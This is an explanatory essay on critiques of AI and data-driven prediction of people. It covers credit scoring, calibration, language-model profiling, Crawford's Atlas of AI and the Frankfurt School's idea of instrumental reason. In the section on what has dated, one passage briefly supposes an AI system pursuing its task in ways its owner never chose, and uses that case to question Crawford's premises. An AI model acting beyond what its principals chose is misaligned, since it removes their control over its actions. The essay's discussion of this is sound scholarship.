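# The critique of quantifying, tracking and predicting people with AI

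## How people become data and predictions

Banks, courts, hospitals, employers and advertisers make decisions about people they hardly know, and many of them now consult a computer's forecast first. A program compares records of what a person has earned, bought, clicked on or failed to pay with other people's records, and estimates what that person will do. American companies adopted computers in the 1960s. Within a decade, according to *How Everything Became Data* (Tarnoff, 2023), they kept databases on millions of people and had begun to use statistics to choose whom to lend to and whom to send advertising. Public bodies also use such predictions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which over 60% of Americans lived in places where judges consult risk scores before deciding whom to release ahead of trial.

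A long line of critics argues that AI and other data-driven systems reduce people to measured patterns, use the patterns to predict what people will do, and use the predictions to steer them. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) is a central recent statement of this critique, which has roots in the work of German social theorists of the 1940s. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on how records about people are turned into decisions, and on who makes which choices in that process.

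### From record to decision

A lender considering a small loan knows only what someone decided to record about the applicant. Companies that practise behavioural tracking, the continuous recording of clicks, movements, purchases or keystrokes, hold far more than any loan form asks for, but their records also have systematic gaps. The city of Boston once collected pothole reports through Street Bump, a phone app that detected bumps automatically. In the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan repeat Crawford's observation that the data reflected smartphone ownership, which was lower in poorer districts and in areas with many elderly residents. Records are also often kept for purposes other than prediction. Liu and colleagues point out that institutions collect most of their data for administration, and that a hospital's files exist largely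 to support its billing.

Somebody then has to quantify the record, which means turning qualities, acts or judgements into numbers that a computer can compare and add up. Suppose the lender's analyst chooses four traits: income band, years in the present job, whether the applicant rents or owns, and whether he or she has missed a payment in the past two years. Those entries are now the applicant's profile, the set of recorded and inferred traits by which a system represents one person. The analyst has decided which traits count and where to divide the income bands. Anything without a field on the form is left out, sometimes with absurd results. The textbook's second chapter, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, describes an automated assessment for people who needed a state-provided caregiver, in which an assessor filling in the field on foot problems recorded that an amputee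 had none.

A lender that uses a predictive model must define what the model predicts. The lender wants to know whether an applicant is creditworthy, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that lenders invented creditworthiness to solve a problem of their own, and that it is not a property people either have or lack. Since it can't be measured directly, the analyst picks a measurable proxy, such as a payment more than 90 days late. Arrests similarly stand in for crime, and medical costs for medical need. Human decision-makers usually consider the broader question, such as how well a candidate will do the job. Guerdan (2023) observes in *Ground(less) Truth* that predictive models are instead trained to predict whatever label an existing dataset contains. A poor proxy does more damage than a poorly recorded trait, because its error affects every prediction. Even an outcome that can be recorded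 perfectly may hide a choice about which cases to count as the same. A court knows exactly who failed to appear for trial, but its records don't distinguish a defendant who fled from one who could not get time off work.

After choosing traits and a proxy, the analyst fits a rule to past cases. The simplest rule is a count. If the lender's files hold 1,000 past borrowers who share all four of the applicant's traits, and 200 of them defaulted, the applicant's predicted chance of default is 20 percent. With hundreds of traits, no two people match exactly, so machine learning replaces the count with a formula that weights each trait by how closely it was associated with the outcome in the past. Either way, someone has to choose which years, region and kind of loan the past cases come from. Philosophers call the resulting group a reference class, and choosing one is harder than it looks. A committee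 that writes lending rules by hand debates how much a steady job should count, whereas a team that fits a model calculates such weights from the data and mostly debates what to predict.

A model built from past records of some people can be used to make predictions about others. *The Ethics of AI* (Mühlhoff, 2025) describes a social media platform on which a small share of users state their sexual orientation. The platform can fit a model that links these users' likes and group memberships to their stated orientation, then use it to predict the orientation of everyone who left the field blank.

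The lender's rule gives the new applicant a score, a number that places one person on the scale of the predicted outcome. This applicant's score is 200 divided by 1,000, or 20%. The score is a statistical prediction, which is a forecast about a person made by a fixed rule from recorded traits rather than by a human expert judging the case.

What does the 20% mean? Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, give the standard test. A score is calibrated over a population if, for every value r,

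P(outcome occurs | score = r) = r.

If a credit score is calibrated, one in five of the people who score 20% should default. Calibration describes groups, and it is easy to achieve. If a tenth of all borrowers default, a rule that scores every applicant at 10% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the lender choose between them. Analysts therefore use a second measure, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. A rule can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so somebody has to choose which measure matters, and also whether the loan officer sees "20%" or just "high risk".

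The last step is to apply a threshold, the score at which the decision changes. This lender refuses anyone who scores above 15%, so it refuses the applicant. About 80 of every 100 similar people it refuses would have repaid.

A lender can have good reason to refuse 100 applicants even when 80 of them would repay. Suppose it earns 150 dollars on each loan that is repaid and loses 850 on each default. Lending to all 100 would bring in 80 × 150 = 12,000 dollars and lose 20 × 850 = 17,000. The lender breaks even at the default risk p where (1 − p) × 150 = p × 850, which gives p = 0.15. If a public guarantee cut the loss on a default to 500 dollars, the break-even risk would rise to 150/650, about 23%, and an applicant with the same 20% risk would get the loan. Thresholds come from weighing two kinds of error in this way or, as Liu and colleagues note, from a budget, and the data do not fix them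 in either case. A lender with money for 500 loans, for example, may go down the list until the money runs out.

The figure of 80 is an estimate based on the assumption that new applicants resemble past borrowers, who had all been approved under some earlier rule. The lender can never find out which 80 they were, because it can't observe whether people would have repaid loans they never received.

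### When the predictor is a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, let someone skip most of this preparation. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine such models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including location, income and sex. The best model's first guess agreed about 85% of the time with human labellers who had studied the same profiles. When one user complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre, without anyone first assembling a file of commuters with known home towns. Profiling has since become cheaper and more thorough. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that an agent searching the public web can compile a largely accurate profile of a person in minutes, for a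 few dollars.

A profile of a person can consist of written notes instead of columns of data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had stored in its "memory" about users, drawn from chat histories donated by 80 people. In 96% of cases, the researchers found no request from the user to remember anything. Of the entries, 52% held psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure over career decisions. No analyst chose these traits in advance. The software selects what to keep during the conversation, so it records and categorizes the information in one step.

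A language model can also produce a probability that looks just like the lender's 20%. Cruz and colleagues turned a row of US census data into short sentences about a person, asked a model a multiple-choice question (is this person's income above 50,000 dollars?), and read off the probability it gave each answer. Other researchers use similar prompts to ask which party someone with a given description would support or how they would answer a survey.

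The lender's 20% is based on 1,000 files, and anyone with access can check which ones. Those files define the population for which the score holds. A language model's answer has no such set of files behind it, so Cruz and colleagues had to specify the population in the prompt as US residents surveyed in 2018. One set of scores cannot in general be calibrated for several populations at once.

In practice these models tend to rank people better than they estimate their risk. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, ran 316 prediction tasks on 31 datasets without giving the models any labelled past cases. GPT-4o ranked cases well, with a median AUC of 0.82, but the probabilities were typically poor, and on many tasks they were consistently too high or consistently too low. Such errors matter a great deal when decisions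 depend on a fixed threshold. A model that ranks applicants perfectly but adds ten percentage points to everyone's risk will, at a cut-off of 15%, reject people whose real risk is 6%. Success on one question was also a poor guide to success on another question from the same dataset. All of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well be better calibrated.

Records of past loans still help lenders predict who will have trouble repaying. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri and colleagues, 2025) compared three small open language models, given no labelled past cases, with a model fitted to past loans. The fitted model reached an AUC of 0.73, and the language models reached between 0.61 and 0.67. *JevRisk* (2026) took a language model built for decisions and tested it on real loan applicants, also without labelled past cases. It beat models fitted to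 100 or 300 cases, matched the better of them at 1,000 and fell behind at 3,000. It could therefore appeal to a new lender with few past cases. But its AUC on those applicants was 0.628, which means that when one applicant who had payment difficulties was paired with one who did not, it ranked the two correctly about 63 times in 100.

Despite these differences, the two kinds of predictor share the features that critics object to most. Weidinger and colleagues note in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) that a language model, like other statistical models, can yield correct inferences about someone purely from correlations in data about other people. The Melbourne guess, for example, is based on how other people use a phrase. Two applicants with identical descriptions may still have different outcomes. Someone also has to choose the question, the permitted answers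 and the threshold.

### Measured, predicted, steered

Critics often accuse institutions of measuring, predicting and steering people without separating the three charges, but any one of them can be true when the others are false.

A census measures everyone but doesn't predict anything about a particular person, so people who object to it object to its categories or to being watched. Prediction raises a separate objection. In Mühlhoff's example, users withheld a fact about themselves, but the platform estimated it from what others had disclosed. A borrower who is refused a loan because of what 200 other people did has the same kind of complaint, even if every entry in their profile is accurate.

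Steering means using a profile to change what a person does. The usual method is targeting, which means choosing a message, price or offer based on the person's profile. A magazine advertisement looks the same to every reader. According to Mühlhoff, an online advertising system estimates how likely each user is to click on each advertisement and uses those estimates to choose which one to show. The lender in the example measures and predicts but does not steer, because it only turns applicants away.

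Predicting people and steering them require estimates of different quantities, so someone who can do the first can't necessarily do the second. Liu and colleagues write Y(0) for a person's outcome if nobody intervenes, Y(1) for the outcome if somebody does, and X for the person's recorded traits. Predicting what happens without intervention means estimating E[Y(0) | X], the average of that outcome among people with the same traits. Steering requires E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the average difference the intervention makes for them. Suppose a lender's payment reminders would cut defaults from 20% to 19% in one group of borrowers and from 12% to 6% in another. A score that predicts defaults without reminders ranks the first group as riskier, but reminders prevent six times as many defaults per borrower in the second.

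Real programmes show the same gap. Liu and colleagues cite a Wisconsin system that flags pupils at risk of dropping out. An observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on how the pupils fared. They also cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where advisers who used student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. These advisers were also steering students, but few of the students are likely to resent it.

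Critics place all three charges under a more general one, instrumental rationality, which the Frankfurt School of social theorists called "instrumental reason". This is reasoning about the most effective means to a given end, without considering whether the end is worth pursuing. The charge applies to measuring, predicting and steering people alike, because an institution can perfect any of these without discussing why it does them.

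A well-known American case shows why the distinction between means and ends matters in practice. A health-care system used predicted medical costs as a proxy for medical need when it chose patients for extra care. The algorithm underestimated how much Black patients would benefit, because they had cost less to treat than other patients who were equally sick. Most accounts treat this as a badly chosen proxy that a better one would fix. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* raises another possibility, that the system's managers may have wanted to reduce costs all along, regardless of whose health suffered. If so, the problem was their goal, which the proxy served well.

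## Kate Crawford's argument in Atlas of AI

Throughout *Atlas of AI*, Crawford is suspicious of the goals behind AI systems as well as the proxies they use. Crawford, who has worked in universities and at Microsoft Research, wants readers to ask what any AI system optimises, for whom, and who gets to decide. Much of the book is about mines, data centres and labour, including the Amazon warehouses where staff must keep pace with software. She discusses predicting people mainly in the chapters on classification, emotion and the state, and readers have to piece her argument together from those chapters and the conclusion.

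### The argument in premises

Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Prediction requires simplification. Nobody can forecast what people will do without first reducing the complexity of their lives to a clean signal.
2. Simplification works through classification. People who differ get the same label so that a computer can count and compare them. Crawford calls this "transmuting difference into computable sameness".
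3. The labels and the data behind them are proxies. Whoever chooses them picks out some features and ignores countless others.
4. Institutions then take the proxies for the truth.
5. The institutions that can afford such systems also decide what the systems optimise, and they decide in their own interest.

Crawford concludes that AI applied to people mostly strengthens the states and companies that run it, and that cleaning up the data won't change this.

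The lender's credit score satisfies the first three premises, but it isn't obvious that this alone wrongs anybody. A rule that treats many borrowers as one group can forecast only because it ignores most of what is true of each of them. The argument therefore depends on the last two premises. Premise 4 is about mistaking a proxy for the truth, which people can avoid. A loan officer who remembers that most refused applicants would have repaid avoids it. Premise 5 is about interests, and it could hold even if every proxy were perfect.

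Crawford's claim that AI systems "primarily" benefit the institutions they serve is also a generalisation with exceptions. The advisers at Georgia State University plainly helped the students whose data they used. Crawford could answer that the university gained too, and "primarily" allows for others to benefit, but then who benefits most has to be checked case by case.

### Abstraction, extraction and enchantment

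Crawford argues that many people regard AI as neutral, even though it serves its owners, partly because of what she calls the "twin moves of abstraction and extraction". Extraction is taking minerals, energy, cheap labour and data, much of it from people unable to refuse. Abstraction is presenting the finished system as if none of these had gone into it.

She illustrates this with two pictures. A diagram from the company DeepMind shows what its program AlphaGo Zero learned about the board game Go, but includes no machines, workers or electricity. A blueprint of Google's data centre in The Dalles, Oregon, shows three buildings of 68,680 square feet each, which by a 2008 estimate would use as much energy as 82,000 homes. When the material is data about people, both moves apply to the same object. For example, a developer copies someone's holiday photograph from the web and then treats it as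 raw material, disregarding who owns it and the occasion on which it was taken.

The other part of the answer is enchanted determinism, the habit of seeing AI as beyond understanding and yet certain in its predictions. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) starts from the sociologist Max Weber's view that modern people had stopped believing in mysterious forces because they thought they could in principle master everything by calculation. Deep learning, which fits many-layered networks to very large datasets, conflicts with this view because it is entirely calculation, yet its builders often can't explain why it works so well, and some call it alchemy or a "black art".

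Campolo and Crawford's main example of what this does to people is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used a neural network to guess sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. The model was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski suggested that faces contain more information about orientation than the human brain can perceive, and that the result was consistent with a theory about prenatal hormones. Campolo and Crawford object that this treated an accuracy figure as an explanation. Their objection seems right, because people choose their dating photographs, and a high score alone doesn't show whether the model relied on the shape of a face or on grooming, pose or lighting.

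The practical worry is that people can avoid responsibility for a system by claiming that nobody understood it well enough to know what it would do. Crawford reports that governments often disclaim responsibility for the systems they buy in this way. Thomasen and Kellen (2025) develop the point for lawyers in *Smoke & Mirrors*, arguing that developers' talk of magic helps them avoid legal and moral responsibility.

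### ImageNet's "debtors"

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs, first presented in 2009, which researchers used for a decade to train and compare image-recognition programs. Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen examined its pictures of people, and their *Excavating AI* (2019) lists categories such as "debtor", "snob", "kleptomaniac" and "loser", along with many slurs. One photograph labelled "snob" shows a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat with one arm over her pregnant stomach. "Assistant professor" and "associate professor" are separate categories, although a person's face doesn't show the difference. Crawford and Paglen compare this labelling to physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from a person's features.

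*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the ImageNet team, describes how photographs came to be filed under nouns like "debtor". The team took the nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and typed each one into image search engines. Online workers then saw the noun with a batch of results and clicked on every picture that matched. Search engines return the most distinctive pictures they have, even for words that no picture can show. A search for "Bahamian", for example, brings up people in traditional costume. People who are asked whether a picture shows a given thing also tend to say yes. So a category like "debtor" can fill with photographs even though a photograph can't show debt, and without anyone involved believing that it can.

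In 2019 the team revised the person categories. Twelve graduate students marked 1,593 of the 2,832 labels as offensive or sensitive. Online workers rated the remaining 1,239 from 1 to 5 for how easily each word called up a mental image, and the team recommended against using the 1,081 that scored below 4, which left 158. In a response published in The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen applauded the first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper problems. In *Atlas of AI* Crawford adds that the team continued to support the automatic classification of people from photographs.

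Yang and colleagues concede much of this in their own paper. They write that a "safe" label is only one that isn't offensive in itself, and that inferring it from a picture may still be impossible, useless or unethical. Some of their ratings were also misleading. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5 because people can easily picture a daughter, although nothing in a photograph marks a woman as one.

They also ran an experiment that supports Crawford's fourth premise better than most of what she cites. They trained a network to sort photographs into 143 of the inoffensive person categories. It was right 63.8% of the time on categories that people had rated as easy to picture and 53.0% of the time on the rest. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. For "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, it reached 89%, because the search engines had mostly returned pictures of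 artefacts. A program can therefore score well on a category that isn't visible in people, because it has learned what search engines return for a word. Treating its score as evidence that the category is visible mistakes a proxy for the truth.

The repair was also rarely adopted. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, checked 65 published models trained on the larger versions of ImageNet and found that only one used the revised version, although 20 came out after its release. The revised version still contained 25,593 images from deleted categories under other labels. "Stranger" was still among the 158 categories, and they ask to whom the person pictured is a stranger. They call the underlying fault "automated essentialism", the assumption that a person has a fixed identity that a machine can identify from a picture.

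The ImageNet case doesn't identify anyone harmed by a system trained on the dataset. Researchers mostly used it for recognising objects, and the 1,000 categories in its annual competition included only three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. Crawford and Paglen had to train their own program on the person labels to show how they would work in use. Luccioni and Crawford acknowledge that they can't tell how many commercial systems were trained on the dataset. The people in the photographs already have grounds for complaint because nobody asked for their consent, but the case is better evidence of how bad labels arise than of their later effects.

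### Reading feelings from faces

Crawford traces the central idea of the emotion-recognition industry to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who claimed that there is a small set of universal emotions and that observers can read them directly from the face. Companies sell software built on this idea for use in decisions about people in hiring, education and policing. The European Union has since barred most such uses in workplaces and schools.

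Crawford and Paglen describe a widely used training set from 1998 in which ten Japanese women make seven facial expressions, six showing emotions and one neutral. The women were posing in a laboratory, so a program trained on the pictures learns what posed anger looks like.

An employer can infer from a scowl that an applicant is angry only if angry people scowl fairly often, which psychologists call reliability, and people who aren't angry rarely scowl, which they call specificity. Suppose one applicant in ten is angry, and that 40% of angry applicants scowl, as do 10% of the others, perhaps because they are concentrating. Among 1,000 applicants, 40 who are angry and 90 who aren't would scowl. If software reported anger at every scowl, more than two-thirds of its reports would be wrong.

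In a 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues concluded that people scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than chance would predict. But they also found that the way people express an emotion varies a great deal with culture, situation and person, and that a scowl often expresses something other than anger.

Later experiments mostly support the same conclusion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021), researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotions. Only the expressions for fear, happiness and surprise were even moderately reliable and specific, and viewers judged the same face differently when they knew the scenario. Good actors may avoid stock expressions on purpose, so the study probably overstates how much expressions vary in ordinary life. Evidence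 from remote societies is more directly relevant to Ekman, who did some of his own research in Papua New Guinea. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception.

There is also evidence on the other side. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) describes an experiment across North America, Europe and Japan in which a neural network measured 36 facial and head movements in each of 45,231 videos of people's reactions. The paper reports 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. Faces clearly carry information, and more kinds of it than a list of six emotions allows. But a pattern can hold across tens of thousands of videos even if many guesses about individuals are wrong, and in an interview the guess is about one individual.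 *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* (Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori, 2023) describes the scientific debate as still open and stresses that much of the expression is in the rest of the body and in the context.

Crawford called emotion detection "at best incomplete and at worst misleading". This evidence supports "incomplete", and "misleading" fits products whose makers claim to read an inner state from a face alone. But this criticism is about validity, and better science could in principle answer it. A system that also used voice, posture, context and a record of the person's usual behavior might be right much more often. Crawford would be unlikely to welcome that system in a job interview, and her reason would then have to be the fifth premise, about whom the system serves.

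### Judged by metadata

Crawford finds the proxy with the gravest consequences, metadata, in the intelligence agencies. Metadata are the records that surround a communication, such as who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Crawford worked through the archive of documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked in 2013, and found in it the idea about people that "you shall know them by their metadata".

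The extreme case is the drone strike. US officials called a strike on a specific, known person a personality strike. In a signature strike, the attackers don't know who the target is, only that his recorded pattern of behaviour resembles a terrorist's. The NSA would locate a suspect's phone or SIM card, and the military would then strike whoever had it. "We kill people based on metadata," said Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA. This approach infers allegiance from behaviour and identity from a phone. Either inference can be wrong on its own, since an innocent man may travel the same roads as a militant, and a militant may lend his phone to a cousin.

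As evidence that the strikes were imprecise, Crawford cites a 2014 report by the legal organisation Reprieve, which estimated that attempts to kill 41 individuals had killed 1,147 people. The number is appalling, but it doesn't show how often the signature itself picked out the wrong person, which remains unknown. By Crawford's own definition, attempts to kill particular individuals are personality strikes, not signature strikes. The total also doesn't separate people whom the data misidentified from people who were near a correctly identified target.

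Crawford gives an example from the refugee crisis of 2015, when IBM developed an experimental "terrorist credit score" meant to pick out Islamic State fighters among people fleeing Syria. It used social media posts, official lists of the drowned and an invented dataset modelled on what border guards can see. If 100 fighters were hidden among a million refugees, and the score caught 90 of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of everybody else, it would flag about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be a fighter. Fighters would be too rare for even a score this accurate to identify them reliably, and this objection does not depend on a theory of power or classification.

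Crawford argues that the same habits of thought then spread from spy agencies to welfare offices. Michigan's MiDAS system treated almost any discrepancy in a claimant's record as possible evidence of unemployment fraud, and it wrongly flagged more than 40,000 residents. The state seized tax refunds, docked wages and demanded penalties of four times the disputed amount. Many people went bankrupt before the victims won in court.

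This is the best-documented harm among her examples, but it doesn't fit parts of her theory well. Enchantment explains little of it, because a rule that treats a mismatch as fraud isn't mysterious. According to Crawford, the system also cost Michigan far more than it saved. The institution that chose what to optimise was therefore badly served by its choice, which one wouldn't expect from premise 5. The case does fit premise 4, because officials treated a discrepancy as a crime.

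### Can the fault be repaired?

The philosopher Nahum Brown doubts that Crawford ever settles whether the problem lies in how officials read the proxy, which better officials could fix, or in classification itself, which nobody could fix. In *Ethics and AI Classification*, Brown (2025) finds five arguments in Crawford's chapter on classification, three of which allow that the problem could be fixed.

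- **Better categories.** The labels are careless or prejudiced, and with enough money, expertise and regular revision somebody can write fair ones. This was the ImageNet team's own view.
- **A better society.** The labels repeat prejudices that are built into language, law and wealth, so they will improve only as those do. Crawford's account of Samuel Morton, who ranked races by measuring skulls in the nineteenth century, and of the later exposure of his evidence can support this reading.
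- **People are not things.** Brown supplies the reasoning from Immanuel Kant, for whom a person is an end in himself or herself and never merely a means. A catalogue may sort apples. It should leave people out, or find ways of describing them that respect this difference.

On the other two arguments no revision will do.

- **Power.** Drawing a category is always an exercise of power over whoever falls into it. A scheme with many genders imposes less than a scheme with two, but it still imposes.
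- **The technical worldview.** To become data, a thing has to lose its context, and its qualities have to become quantities. Collecting more data only repeats the loss.

Brown thinks Crawford mostly rejects the first two and leans towards the argument from power, but never commits to it and often conflates power with the technical worldview. Crawford takes her argument from power from Michel Foucault, for whom power has no identifiable author, yet she keeps asking who decides. If some identifiable person decides, others can demand a say, and the fault starts to look repairable. Brown nevertheless calls the ambiguity productive.

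The book is less useful to readers who have to act on it. If the first argument is right, the remedy is to hire better editors. If the last is right, the options are to limit the damage or give up. In practice, Crawford calls for refusing some uses of AI altogether. This fits the two pessimistic arguments, though one could equally refuse a system because repairing it would take too long.

Crawford has since been more definite, in a paper with Luccioni that Brown doesn't discuss. They condemn labelling people's identity from images without their consent. They present the Casual Conversations dataset, whose subjects agreed to take part, were paid and stated their own age and gender, as a first step in the right direction. That dataset still puts people into categories, so if it is an improvement, ImageNet's faults lay largely in who did the labelling and on what evidence, both of which people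 can change. This comes closest to Brown's third argument, that people are not things.

### The objection that all thought classifies

Every common noun groups things that differ. A doctor who diagnoses measles ignores nearly everything else about the child, and should. If naming a thing distorts it, the same is true of all language, including Crawford's own "workers", "refugees" and "communities of color", and the argument gives no particular reason to worry about computers. Crawford is open to this objection because she and Paglen write that to name a thing is a means of "reifying the existence of that category", and they include even "corn" among the concepts that training sets wrongly assume are fixed. *Excavating “Excavating AI”* (2020) applies the point to Crawford and Paglen themselves, arguing that they wrongly group datasets with very different origins, purposes and terms of consent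 under the single category "training set".

The best reply is to concede that all classification simplifies and that much of it is harmless or useful, and to defend a narrower claim. Classification becomes objectionable when the evidence can't support the category, as a photograph can't support "debtor", and when the person classified has no chance to answer. Somebody who calls a neighbour a snob can hear the neighbour's side and reconsider, but a label in a dataset gets copied into models whose makers have never looked at it, and the survey of 65 models suggests that corrections to the dataset don't reach those models. Brown adds that people find a machine's categories harder to resist because the machine looks like an impartial expert and they can't see the choices its makers made.

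This reply works well for ImageNet and emotion recognition. It is much weaker against the lender, who takes "missed a payment in the past two years" from a ledger that can support it, and the applicant may be able to dispute the entry. To object to a credit score built from accurate records, Crawford needs either the premise about interests or an argument, which she only hints at, that people have a claim not to be judged by what others like them did.

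### What has dated since 2021

Some of the book's remarks about AI itself no longer hold. Its best-known line is that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". The first half is about minerals, energy and labour, and is still right. In support of the second half, Crawford treats the idea that enough training or resources could produce humanlike intelligence as a myth. She cites, among others, Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the first chatbot and came to regret the ambitions around it. She also describes a hidden workforce whose labelling makes systems "seem more intelligent than they are". But hidden labellers can't explain how, by late 2026, AI agents were completing software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for generations. Crawford and Paglen also wondered whether getting computers to describe what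 they see would "always be a problem". Current models describe photographs in ordinary sentences, without a fixed list of nouns.

Most of the argument still holds despite this, because none of the five premises is that AI performs badly. Campolo and Crawford say explicitly that enchanted determinism sets in when systems succeed, and a more capable system gives people more reason to take its output for the truth. Models that describe images freely don't need ImageNet's list of labels, but an insurer can still ask one whether the man in a photograph looks like a debtor, in which case the insurer has chosen the category. Better AI could do more to weaken the case against emotion recognition, which depends on the software being unable to do what its sellers claim.

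The fifth premise, that an AI system serves whoever decides what it optimises, depends on the system doing what its owner set it to do. Crawford dismisses the fear of superintelligence as a story that treats algorithms as independent agents and distracts from the people behind them. But the premise would be false for a system that pursued its task in ways its owner never chose, because that system would not be serving its owner. This part of her argument therefore requires AI to have as little autonomy as she took it to have in 2021.

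## The charge of instrumental reason, from Horkheimer to Weizenbaum

Crawford asks whose ends an AI system serves. Some older critics worried more generally that modern people have become very good at finding means and have stopped reasoning about ends. German sociologists and philosophers developed this idea between the early 1900s and the 1960s, with factories, armies and government offices in mind. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum applied it to computers.

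### Two kinds of reason

The sociologist Max Weber distinguished two ways of acting rationally. In value-rational action, people do something because they believe it is right in itself, as a witness may tell the truth regardless of the consequences. In purposive-rational action, they pursue a goal and weigh the means and side effects. Purposive rationality was broader than what later writers call instrumental rationality, because it allowed for weighing one goal against another. But Weber did not think reason could show that anyone's ultimate values were correct.

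Weber saw purposive rationality spreading through business, law and above all the state, a process he called rationalisation. Mökander and Schroeder (2024) explain in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* that he saw both a benefit and a drawback. A bureaucracy applies the same impersonal rules to everybody, which makes it more efficient and more equal than rule by custom or favour. The drawback is the "iron cage", in which people have less and less room to act outside the rules. A credit-scoring formula, for example, doesn't favour the manager's relatives, but applicants can't argue with it.

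Max Horkheimer, who directed the Frankfurt School's institute and took it into exile when the Nazis came to power, turned Weber's description into a criticism. *Eclipse of Reason* (Horkheimer, 1947) contrasts subjective with objective reason. Subjective reason, his term for instrumental rationality, deals with "the adequacy of procedures for purposes more or less taken for granted". It counts a thing as reasonable if it is good for something else, ultimately for somebody's self-preservation. Objective reason, which Horkheimer finds in Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists, assumes that the world itself has a rational order and that a person's aims are reasonable if they fit it. These philosophers treated reasoning about means as only one part of reason. Horkheimer argues that over several centuries subjective reason displaced objective reason, because the critical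 thinking that had undermined superstition went on to undermine the idea of a rational order too.

Horkheimer argued in 1947 that what is left of reason is "the ability to calculate probabilities" and so to match means to a given end. That description also fits a lender's risk model well. He also complained that modern society classifies everybody: "The pigeon-hole into which a man is shoved circumscribes his fate."

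His main fear was political. If reason can't judge ends, people who object to a dictatorship can only say that it harms their interests, and those who benefit from it have no reason to care.

Horkheimer's argument allows real reasoning about ends only if the world has a rational order, but people argue about ends all the time without assuming one. A hospital board deciding whether to favour the sickest patients or the cheapest to treat may change its mind when a member asks the others to imagine being the patient who has to wait. Horkheimer held that, from the subjective point of view, people can compare two aims only as means to a third. That describes some of the board's arguments, but imagining oneself in the patient's place isn't a calculation about means. Horkheimer noticed that Bertrand Russell went on condemning horrors although he held that ethical judgements are neither true nor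 false, and he credited Russell with the courage to be inconsistent. One could equally conclude from Russell's example that people can criticise ends before philosophers agree on what makes the criticism true.

### Calculation and domination

Horkheimer and the philosopher Theodor Adorno wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which first circulated in 1944. In its opening chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, "enlightenment" means any attempt to free people from fear by mastering nature through knowledge, not just the eighteenth-century movement. Horkheimer and Adorno argue that enlightened thinkers come to distrust whatever fails "the standard of calculability and utility". Market society, they write, "makes dissimilar things comparable by reducing them to abstract quantities". Crawford makes a very similar complaint about turning difference into "computable sameness".

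They illustrate the change by comparing a sacrifice with a laboratory experiment. People who sacrificed a deer in place of a daughter considered the deer they chose sacred and irreplaceable, whereas a rabbit in an experiment is only a specimen that any other rabbit could replace. The loan applicant is like the rabbit, because anyone else with the same four traits would have received the same 20%.

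The chapter then moves from calculation to control, arguing that an enlightened mind relates to things as a dictator relates to people, whom he knows "to the extent that he can manipulate them". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* points out that formal reasoning and instrumental reasoning are not obviously the same. Horkheimer and Adorno connect them by equating formal reasoning with the drive to make nature calculable, and what is calculable with what is useful. But being able to calculate something often doesn't make it possible to control it. An astronomer can calculate the time of an eclipse to the second but can do nothing about it. A lender may likewise know quite accurately who will default without knowing how to prevent it, because predicting an outcome and changing it require different estimates.

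Horkheimer and Adorno also grant that enlightenment dissolved the old injustice of direct rule by masters, and they call it a blessing that a person's birth doesn't matter in the market. But they object that people then had to shape themselves to fit what would sell. Someone who stays in a dull job to protect a credit score is a small modern example.

Herbert Marcuse, another member of the school, focused on technology itself. Delanty and Harris (2021), in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, trace his view from a 1941 essay to *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). In the essay he argued, with Nazi Germany in mind, that technology can promote authoritarian rule, and in the book he wrote that "the technological society is a system of domination". Marcuse accepted that a machine can serve different purposes, but he held that it is never neutral in practice because people always build and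 use it within a particular social order. He also thought domination could be comfortable, because industry creates new needs and then satisfies them, and people who see themselves in the things they own stop imagining that society could be different.

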